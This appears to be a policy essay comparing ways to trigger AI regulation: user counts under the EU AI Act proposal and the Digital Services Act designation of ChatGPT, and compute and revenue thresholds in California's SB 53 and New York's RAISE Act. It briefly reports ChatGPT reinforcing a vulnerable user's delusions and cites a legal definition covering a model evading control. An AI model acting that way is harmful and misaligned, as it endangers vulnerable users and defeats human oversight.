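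The choice of N affects how easily a company could avoid the trigger. Suppose N is 5 and an app automatically chooses between three models. A person who asks 12 questions in a month, four answered by each model, would not count as a user of any of them. A regulator could prevent this by counting closely related models as one, much as the Commission already treats a provider's later updates as part of the same model.

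### Why downloads and surveys are not enough

Outsiders can see how often people download a model from Hugging Face, how many developers have starred it on GitHub and how often people search for its name. Röttger and colleagues reject all of these as measures of reach. A regulator needs to know when the number of people using a model in the EU rises above a threshold or falls back below it. Download counts don't show this, because one company may download a model once and offer it to a million people, while many others download it and never use it. Closed models have no public downloads to count, and companies can easily inflate measures such as social media mentions.

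A regulator could use surveys to count users without the companies' cooperation, but most people do not know which model they are using. They may know that they use ChatGPT but not that a particular version of GPT-4o is answering them, and the Act regulates models, not apps. The regulator would also have to survey a large, representative sample regularly, perhaps every month, as people moved between models.

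*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more favourable to download counts. It recommends that companies hosting models for download report the number of downloads, and that companies running models report the number of users or queries. This is reasonable for tracking how AI spreads through the economy, since a rough measure can show that a model is becoming popular. But a legal duty should be based on a number that a company can't easily dispute.

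### Who reports and how the counts add up

Röttger and colleagues would require reports from any company that makes a model available to users, whether or not it developed the model. They call these companies model providers, using "provider" more broadly than the Act does. The California report also recommends collecting numbers from the companies that distribute models, partly because the developer of an open model often can't track its use. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average score of 15% for transparency about the effects of their models after release.

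Each provider would send the regulator a simple monthly spreadsheet with one line for each general-purpose model. The regulator would add up the numbers for each model. Suppose companies report the following numbers of EU users for one model in a month.

| Who reports | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | People using its own app | 3,000,000 |
| The developer | Companies using its API | 2,000 |
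| One API customer | People using its app | 1,500,000 |
| Another company hosting the model | People using its service | 800,000 |
| **Total** | | **5,302,000** |

Counting only API accounts would give 2,000 users. The total is much more accurate, but it counts some people twice. If 300,000 people use both the developer's app and the API customer's app, the regulator should subtract them, along with the 2,000 API accounts, which are companies. That leaves about 5 million distinct people, so the total is 6% too high.

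Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible, but that depends on how many people use more than one of the services. If everyone who used the other two services also used the developer's app, the model would reach only 3 million people. The regulator could not measure this overlap because companies would report how many users they have, not who those users are.

The total can also be too low. Suppose each of the other 1,999 API customers has an app with 400 users. If the law exempted companies with fewer than 1,000 users, none of these customers would have to report, and the total would miss about 800,000 people. In this example, the missing users outnumber those counted twice. Röttger and colleagues also exclude people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because they expect these users, whom nobody counts, to be too few to matter.

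### Where to set the thresholds

The proposal needs a reporting threshold, above which a company must report its numbers, and a trigger threshold, above which a model's reach becomes relevant to its classification. The reporting threshold would be based on the number of people who send more than N requests to any of the company's general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to revenue or staff numbers because a small company can have many users. A company would keep reporting until it showed that it had fallen below the threshold.

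They suggest a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. They think most people use a small number of large services, so a regulator could set the reporting threshold to cover, say, 90% of all users or the 100 largest companies. For the trigger threshold, they suggest that reach might matter only when a model affects millions of people.

Nobody has the data to set either number precisely, because companies have not had to report user numbers. Röttger and colleagues would therefore start reporting requirements several months before deciding on the exact thresholds. N should be higher than 1, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

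A trigger in the millions and the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII measure different things, so the higher number is not necessarily less strict. The model in the example above, with 2,000 API customers and 5 million users, would probably pass the threshold suggested in the study, but its API customers alone would not reach the annex's figure. A model registered to 12,000 small firms with five employees each would pass the annex's figure while reaching at most 60,000 people at those firms. The study also counts only active users, while availability is enough for the annex.

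Both numbers are far below the 45 million users at which the EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties. ChatGPT passed that threshold with 159.1 million users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

### Whether a user count comes too late

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, makes the main objection to user counts. It argues that the number of users is even less closely related to a model's performance than training compute is, and that it is known only after release, which is too late to catch a dangerous capability. Both points are correct. A cheap model can be popular without being very capable, and a model that can help design a pathogen may need only one malicious user to cause a disaster. A user count therefore can't replace a compute threshold for these risks.

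The timing matters much less for harms that depend on a model's reach, because they arise only once it has many users. A biased chatbot with 500 users is not a danger to society, so a regulator loses little by waiting for it to grow. Transformer's article also concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias.

This reply is good but incomplete, because people continue to use the model while the regulator collects monthly reports and decides what to do. If a company puts a new model into an app that already has 50 million users, the model may reach all of them within days. But the company can predict this before release, so a law could require it to report the expected number of users, as the EU already requires an estimate of training compute before a large run. The delay would then mainly affect models that became popular unexpectedly.

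A user-count trigger is also useful only if the duties it imposes reduce the harm. Röttger and colleagues checked this against the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how providers of systemic-risk models should meet their duties. The draft's four main risks all concerned frontier capabilities, and it treated discrimination and threats to democracy as secondary. Some duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, do nothing about political bias. Röttger and colleagues still consider the duties compatible with addressing harms from reach, because a provider could include tests for bias in its risk assessment. This is weak support, since the provider could also leave them out.

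Warning users about bias might help, but it has a drawback. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among economists discussed economic issues with ChatGPT. ChatGPT changed fewer minds when participants had read a warning that it was biased against their party, so the warning also made them less likely to accept what most economists believe.

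Röttger and colleagues do not decide whether the benefits of a reach trigger would outweigh its drawbacks. More companies would take on duties written mainly for frontier models, and the regulator would need experts on social bias as well as on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also warn that rules about bias could be politically contentious, because some governments see bias as a social question and not a matter of technical safety.

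## Laws that already apply by number of users

Several laws outside the AI Act already use the number of users as a trigger. The most developed is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which governs online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, a group that has included ChatGPT since August 2026. California, South Korea and China also impose duties based on user numbers, but narrower ones.

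### How the 45 million trigger works

The threshold of 45 million users is about 10% of the EU's population. According to the recitals of the *Digital Services Act*, very large services can cause different risks to society than smaller ones do and should have duties in proportion. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the threshold to keep it at 10%.

Every online platform and search engine must publish, at least once every six months, its average monthly users in the EU over the previous six months, according to *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the Commission to designate a service with an average of 45 million or more as a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine".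 The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company.

A company can't avoid designation by withholding its user numbers, because the Commission can request them or rely on any other information it has. If the Commission relies on other information, the company gets 10 working days to respond.

A service leaves the category if it stays below 45 million users for a full year. The Commission must then end the designation, and the duties stop four months after it notifies the company. Rijo cites Stripchat, an adult video site whose designation the Commission ended in May 2025. The gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million users and could leave the same way if its audience shrank slightly.

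The DSA defines users broadly, counting anyone who views a service's content at least once in the period, even if they don't register or click on anything. This is a much lower bar than the minimum number of requests that Röttger and colleagues propose for AI models. Where possible, a company should count a person only once even if they use both its website and its app, but the DSA does not require it to track people to do so.

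Zalando, an online fashion retailer, argued in court that these rules were too vague, because companies could count users in different ways and some would overstate their numbers. It also argued that the law should select services by a qualitative test of risk instead of by size. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025. It accepted that some companies may count too many users, but did not see this as a problem because designation depends on passing a threshold, not on the exact number (Garot, 2026, *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*).

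This answer is good for a service with 159 million users but weaker for one close to the threshold. The Court noted that the minimum length of a visit that counts could range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. For a service like Roblox, the choice of minimum could decide whether the duties apply.

Companies also have a reason to undercount, because designated services pay a supervisory fee that rises with their number of users. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and the General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set the counting method in a delegated act. The court gave the Commission a year to adopt one. The Commission has appealed those rulings, and Zalando has appealed the ruling in its own case.

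Averaging over six months delays the trigger for services that grow quickly. If a new chatbot has no EU users for four months, 60 million in the fifth and 100 million in the sixth, its average is about 27 million. That is below the threshold, even though the chatbot now reaches more than a fifth of the EU population. The DSA partly addresses this by letting regulators ask fast-growing services to report more often.

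### How ChatGPT became a search engine

OpenAI reports user numbers for ChatGPT search, which looks up web pages and uses them to write an answer. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest is from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Reporting period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
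|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The average for the period to March 2025 was just below the threshold. Since the numbers were rising steeply, ChatGPT search had probably passed 45 million in some of those months. OpenAI first published an average above the threshold in October 2025. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded that the Commission was assessing the figures and had to consider language models "case-by-case" (The News, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*). The Commission was still assessing the matter in late April 2026, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

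The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, about 15 months after it first reported a number of users above the threshold. The reported number grew by more than half in the first year of that period.

Nobody disputed that the number was high enough, but the 45 million trigger applies only to online platforms and search engines, and it was not obvious that a chatbot was either. Under Article 3(j), a search engine must let people look for information across the whole web, at least in principle, and can return results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that a chatbot can meet this definition because the results do not have to be a list of links.

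In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) find further support in recital 119 of the AI Act, which explains that a chatbot can provide a search engine if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. The DSA divides the "intermediary services" it regulates into three types: those that transmit information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it for users. It does not assign search engines to any of these. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries, though other scholars disagree about where search engines belong.

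The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, briefly explains that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". In an earlier Agence Europe article, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

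ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive a designation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, expects the Commission to judge a service by what it does rather than what its provider calls it, so other chatbots that search the web could also qualify once they have enough users.

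### What OpenAI must do

OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service every year. It must also do so before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, under Article 34, part of which appears in Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025). The DSA groups the risks into four categories:

- illegal content and illegal activities
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, media freedom and freedom from discrimination
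- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, including gender-based violence

OpenAI must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce the risks it finds. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* predicts that this will take more continual work for an AI company than for a traditional platform, because models and features change so often. There is also little guidance on when a new model counts as a function with a critical impact.

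Other duties help outsiders check this work. OpenAI must pay for an independent audit each year and, within three months of receiving the audit report, publish it along with the results of its risk assessment. It can leave out confidential information. If regulators ask, it must explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. It must also give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right of access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

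OpenAI must also keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements it shows, including who paid for them and whom they targeted. This requirement could matter a great deal because OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. It had imposed about €870 million in fines by the end of August 2026, according to Hajdari (2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The largest was €550 million for AliExpress, over illegal and counterfeit goods.

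Verfassungsblog cites estimates of the compliance cost for a single large platform that range from $150 million, from the research arm of a technology trade association, to €260 million a year, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Even if these estimates are several times too high, most small companies could not afford to comply, which is a good reason to set the threshold high.

### Whether the duties cover ordinary chat

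OpenAI's published user numbers cover only ChatGPT search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. Vermeulen and Lemoine call search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users.

The gap may be smaller when counted in people than in messages. If each message had a 46% chance of leading to a search, independently of the others, someone who sent five messages in a month would have a 95% chance of using search at least once (1 − 0.54^5). The true share is probably lower, because some people only ask for things like help with their writing, which rarely needs the web. The choice of count did not affect the designation, because the number of search users alone was more than three times the threshold.

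It could greatly affect what OpenAI has to assess. Many of the worst harms attributed to chatbots happen in long personal conversations that need no search. For example, Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation that found ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of an emotionally vulnerable user. If the duties covered only search, OpenAI might not have to assess the risk of such conversations.

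OpenAI's statement after the designation suggests a narrow reading, in which the designation covers only ChatGPT's search feature. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). There is some precedent for dividing an app this way, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. Some uses of ChatGPT, such as asking for a poem, also don't involve search.

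On the other side, the Commission designated ChatGPT by name, and Vermeulen and Lemoine find no sign that the decision separates its functions. Separating them would be hard in practice because ChatGPT itself can decide when to search, and a single conversation may switch in and out of search several times.

The better argument for covering chat comes from Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), as published by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The article requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be one of these related systems. The Commission used similar words when it announced that it would gain powers to investigate the service's functions and, "where applicable, any related system".

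This argument is strong where the same model writes the answers in both modes. If a model is politically biased or too eager to agree with its users, it will probably behave that way whether or not it has searched the web, so OpenAI could not properly assess search without testing the model. The argument is weaker for risks that arise only in chat, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on the model.

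Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it does not search the web, because it was trained on much of the internet and people ask it the same kinds of questions they ask a search engine. This argument is harder to reconcile with the law. Recital 119 of the AI Act refers to chatbots that search websites, which a model does not do when it answers from its parameters. The DSA's definition of a search engine's users also refers to "indexed" information, and a model has no index in the usual sense.

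They also argue that ChatGPT is partly an online platform, because paying users can create and publish their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. Even if this is right, the platform classification would not cover ordinary chats, which ChatGPT does not publish. The DSA also excludes some minor features from its definition of a platform, and OpenAI has not published the number of people who use custom GPTs. How far the duties cover chat will depend mainly on how the Commission or a court interprets "related systems".

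### Regulating a service instead of a model

The DSA's user threshold applies to services, while the AI Act classifies models. ChatGPT therefore remains designated when OpenAI replaces the model behind it. The threshold misses models that reach many people through services that are each too small to qualify. If 50 apps used the same model and each had 2 million different EU users, the model would reach 100 million people, but no app would come close to the threshold of 45 million. The method proposed by Röttger and colleagues would count all 100 million.

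The DSA requires the Commission to designate any platform or search engine that reaches 45 million users, whereas under the AI Act, 10,000 business users only create a presumption that a model meets one of the seven criteria the Commission weighs. The DSA's rule is more predictable, but only for services that fit its categories. A companion chatbot with 60 million EU users would probably fall outside it if it neither searched the web nor published its users' content. Its young users could still face some of the harms to minors and mental health that the DSA is meant to address.

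For services that qualify, the DSA is better suited than the AI Act to harms that grow with use. Röttger and colleagues found that the draft Code of Practice under the AI Act dealt mainly with frontier capabilities, whereas the DSA requires companies to assess effects on elections, minors and well-being. This weakens the case for designating ChatGPT's models under the AI Act on the basis of reach alone, at least if the DSA duties cover chat. The case is stronger for models that reach people through many small apps.

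### California, South Korea and China

California's AI Transparency Act, or SB 942, applies to companies that produce a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. The act does not specify whether the users must be in California or how many months a company must exceed the threshold. The company must offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system made an image, video or audio recording. It must also embed hidden data in these recordings and images to identify their origin, and give users the option of a visible label. These duties do not cover text, which is most of what a chatbot produces.

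A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also added duties from January 2027 for large online platforms, with a threshold of 2 million monthly users in the preceding 12 months. The threshold for AI companies is much lower than the EU's, which seems reasonable because labelling images costs far less than annual audits and risk assessments. The law is separate from SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

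South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses compute and user numbers for different purposes. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that meet certain other conditions. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative to deal with the government on its behalf if it meets any one of several criteria, such as averaging at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year. Other criteria concern revenue. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

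The South Korean threshold is harder to reach than it looks because it counts daily users. A service whose users each used it once a week would need 7 million of them to average 1 million a day. The duty to appoint a representative is also much lighter than the duties under the DSA, since it makes a foreign company easier to contact but does not make its model safer.

China requires a security assessment for online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under rules from 2018, a provider must assess such a service at launch and again if a significant increase in users causes major changes to it. The rules do not specify a number of users. China's 2023 measures on generative AI extended the requirement to public AI services with the same kind of influence.

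In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment and submit a report to the authorities once it had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final rules could set different thresholds.

| Law | User threshold | Period | Main duty | Status |
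|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million in the EU | Monthly average over six months | Risk assessment, mitigation and audit | In force; ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million | Monthly | Detection tool and labels for images, video and audio | Start date of 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 1 million in South Korea | Daily average over three months | Domestic representative for foreign companies | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
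| China, 2018 rules | Significant increase, no number | None given | New security assessment | In force |
| China, draft rules on human-like AI | 1 million registered or 100,000 active | Monthly for active users | Security assessment and report | Draft of December 2025 |

The Chinese draft would apply at a very early stage to a companion chatbot that the DSA would miss. Its threshold for monthly active users is 450 times lower than the EU's, although China has about three times the population. A low threshold makes sense for this kind of service because a chatbot can harm an emotionally dependent user even if few other people use it.

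## Company revenue as a trigger in California and New York

California counts users to decide who must label AI-generated images. Its frontier-model law, SB 53, instead uses training compute and the developer's annual revenue to decide who must guard against catastrophes, as does New York's RAISE Act. Legislators in both states started with spending thresholds and switched to revenue later, mainly to spare small companies.

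### Training cost in SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, was amended to add a $100 million training-cost condition alongside its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that critics expected the bill to cover far more than frontier models as compute became cheaper. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys nearly 3 × 10^26 by 2026. A fixed dollar amount therefore works like a compute threshold that rises as compute gets cheaper.

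Developers above both thresholds would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. A new state board could have changed which models the law covered.

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it regulated systems by scale without considering how they are deployed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

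These objections call for different laws. If deployment matters most, the state should regulate the hospitals and employers that use AI, whatever model they choose. If small models can be dangerous, it needs a test of what models can do. The deployment objection is also weaker for the harms SB 1047 addressed, mass casualties and damage of over $500 million, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so from an ordinary chat window. Neither objection is a reason for a revenue test, but Newsom signed one into law a year later.

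### The working group's comparison of triggers

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. The group's 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sorts possible triggers into four kinds and gives an example of each from another field.

| What the trigger measures | Example for AI | Example from another field | The group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
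| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with up to 10 employees need not keep some injury records | Generic measures are generally undesirable |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Factories need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year | Compute should not be used alone |
| The model itself | Test results on finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain up to 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
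| Impact | Number of commercial users | The DSA's threshold of 45 million users | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

The group recommends starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect startups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse, it should look at test results, and if it worries about disruption from mass adoption, it should look at impact. The group adds that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, since a model that screens job applicants can have more impact than a popular one that writes birthday messages.

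Practical problems may then rule out the best-fitting trigger. User numbers, for example, are known too late to trigger duties about training data. The group also wants outsiders to be able to check the number used as a trigger. It cites an earlier New York AI policy as evidence that many companies may fail to comply when they alone decide whether a rule applies to them.

The group is sceptical of triggers based on characteristics of the company because they can miss some companies and wrongly include others. A small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, as DeepSeek did. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A huge company in another industry, however, would qualify as soon as it started experimenting with AI.

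### How revenue entered SB 53

In early July 2025, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, covered any developer that had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, which Anthropic had suggested that month in its proposal for a transparency law.

The committee justified the change partly by quoting the working group's view that compute alone is an imperfect way to choose whom to regulate. The quotation is a poor justification because the working group was worried that compute is a poor indicator of risk, and a second condition that companies must also meet can only exempt some of them from the law. The committee's other reason, that startups should not bear undue burdens, fits the change much better.

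In September, legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but split the law into two levels. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold now has some basic duties, whereas the July amendment would have left it with none. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists other changes, including two cuts that affect which models the law can reach.

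Under the July bill, a developer that had trained a single model above 10^26 operations had duties for all its foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. It could leave some out of its safety protocol if it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The final law covers only the models that exceed the threshold themselves, so if McCandlish's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 need no transparency report under SB 53.

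The other cut removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation each year from 2027. The attorney general could have replaced the compute test with one based on capabilities or money, but could not have added poorly resourced developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it.

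SB 53 instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend new ones to the legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that a definition covers it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are similar to the working group's practical criteria, and they weigh against using user numbers as a trigger.

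The department must also check that the "large" category still applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". The revenue threshold is therefore a test of which developers can afford the heavier duties. The legislature did not present it as a measure of how many people a model affects.

### Which duties apply to which developers

A company can work out its position under SB 53 in two steps.

1. Has it trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or started training one that it intends to take past that number? If so, it is a frontier developer. Compute used in later fine-tuning counts towards the total.
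2. Did it and its affiliates together have gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year? If so, it is a large frontier developer. An affiliate is any person or company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares the same controlling owner.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers must also |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, with a way to contact the developer | Summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators |
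| Safety plan | No duty | Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No further duty |
| Use of frontier models inside the company | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
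| Public statements | Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Make no materially false statements about following their framework |
| Staff who assess safety risks | Do not retaliate against them for reporting serious dangers | Provide an anonymous internal channel for reports |

The framework is the most demanding of these duties. It must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which weakens the duties in the middle column.

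Suppose a company that earned $300 million in 2025 begins a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in March 2026. It becomes a frontier developer when the run begins. When it releases the model that autumn, it needs to publish only the basic information. If it earns $700 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027 and must then publish a framework.

These provisions concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Political bias with a small effect on each of millions of users would not qualify, however much revenue the model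 earned.

### New York's change from spending to revenue

New York's legislature originally used a spending test in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a large developer was one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute for all its frontier models. A frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or be distilled from a model that did. Hochul signed on the condition that legislators would amend the act, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a version with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

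The two tests cover different companies, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* pointed out while Hochul was still considering the bill. A laboratory that had spent $400 million on compute and earned $20 million in revenue would have had the full duties under the original act but has only the basic duties under the amended one. Using one definition in both states makes compliance easier, but it also means lighter supervision of well-funded laboratories with few sales.

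New York kept or added several rules of its own. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists an exemption for universities doing academic research, a limit to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large frontier developers must file a statement every two years with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help fund it. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. This should ease the working group's concern about companies deciding for themselves whether a law applies, because anyone will be able to see which companies are missing from the list.

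A company is not a frontier developer under New York's act if it only hosts other companies' models or builds applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Whatever its revenue, a company that only offers an app running on someone else's model would have no duties under the act, even if the app had 100 million users.

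By August 2026, three states had laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so the state thresholds may not last.

### How well revenue tracks deployment

Revenue is easy to measure and verify because companies already calculate it for tax authorities and investors, and auditors often check it. A revenue trigger is also hard to evade, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, and the rule on affiliates stops a large group from avoiding the trigger by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. However, SB 53 does not define gross revenue, so it is unclear whether a developer that sells its model through a cloud company should count the full price that customers pay or only its own share.

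Revenue is a much weaker measure of deployment. It covers the whole company, so a retailer with $50 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained one model above 10^26 operations, even if hardly anyone used the model. The compute condition limits this problem, because few retailers will train such a model. But it doesn't help with companies that have many users and little revenue, which the revenue threshold misses.

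A chatbot with 100 million users, 2% of whom pay $20 a month, would earn $480 million a year, just below the $500 million threshold. If 3% paid, it would earn $720 million and its developer would owe the full duties, even though the number of users would be the same. A service that sold only subscriptions at that price would exceed the threshold with about 2.1 million customers. Services near the threshold can therefore differ in audience size by a factor of almost 50.

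Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, widen the gap. Their developer may earn nothing even when other companies offer them to millions of people. A laboratory that uses its models only internally also has no sales from them, though it could still lose control of a model or have one stolen.

The revenue test also takes effect late because it uses the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not become a large frontier developer until the following January. ChatGPT search's reported EU audience grew more than tenfold in less than a year, so a model could gain most of its users during that delay. A law could shorten the delay by using revenue from the last three months, multiplied by four, or the company's own forecast.

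This lag matters less if the revenue test is meant only to find companies that can afford to comply, since a company that has just started to earn money may need time to hire lawyers and safety staff. But then the test addresses fairness, and the legislature still needs another way to find out which models have become important.

### The argument for revenue thresholds

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the most detailed case for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They write for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in startups and has an interest in exempting them. They want to protect what they call "Little Tech" from compliance costs that large companies can easily absorb.

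Much of their argument is about how hard it is to say what a model cost. If one company spends $40 million pre-training a model and a second company spends $10 million fine-tuning it, it is not obvious which cost a law should count for the second company. Their best example is a DeepSeek model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from another DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000. Adding all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research and development would bring the cost closer to $1 billion.

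They also estimate that up to 90% of the true cost of developing a model goes to experiments, data preparation and failed attempts before the final training run. A $100 million threshold that included these costs could cover startups, which have to spend heavily to compete. A revenue trigger avoids the question of which development costs to count because it uses each company's own sales.

This is a good argument against laws that depend on the cost of a model, such as SB 1047. It is less effective against training-compute thresholds, because a law can specify which compute counts, though developers may dispute the details. Appenzeller and Perault object that fixed compute thresholds soon become outdated, but their main example is a 2023 proposal to regulate models with more than 1 billion parameters, which is a limit on size, not compute.

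Appenzeller and Perault go too far in claiming that a revenue threshold focuses on how people use an AI system. Revenue shows that customers paid the company, but not what they used the model for or even whether they were paying for AI. The two also criticize other thresholds for substituting "math and money" for the harms that laws should prevent, but a revenue threshold is itself based on money.

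The level of the revenue threshold also matters. They consider Colorado's proposed $5 million too low and suggest considering figures such as the $100 billion in a Texas proposal, which is 200 times California's threshold. At that level, a company whose main business is AI would not be covered until it was one of the largest companies in the world.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

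Ball and Ramakrishnan also want laws to target companies, but for safety as well as cost. Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier models change too quickly to be a good legal target. The companies that build them change more slowly, and there are only five to ten of them in the United States.

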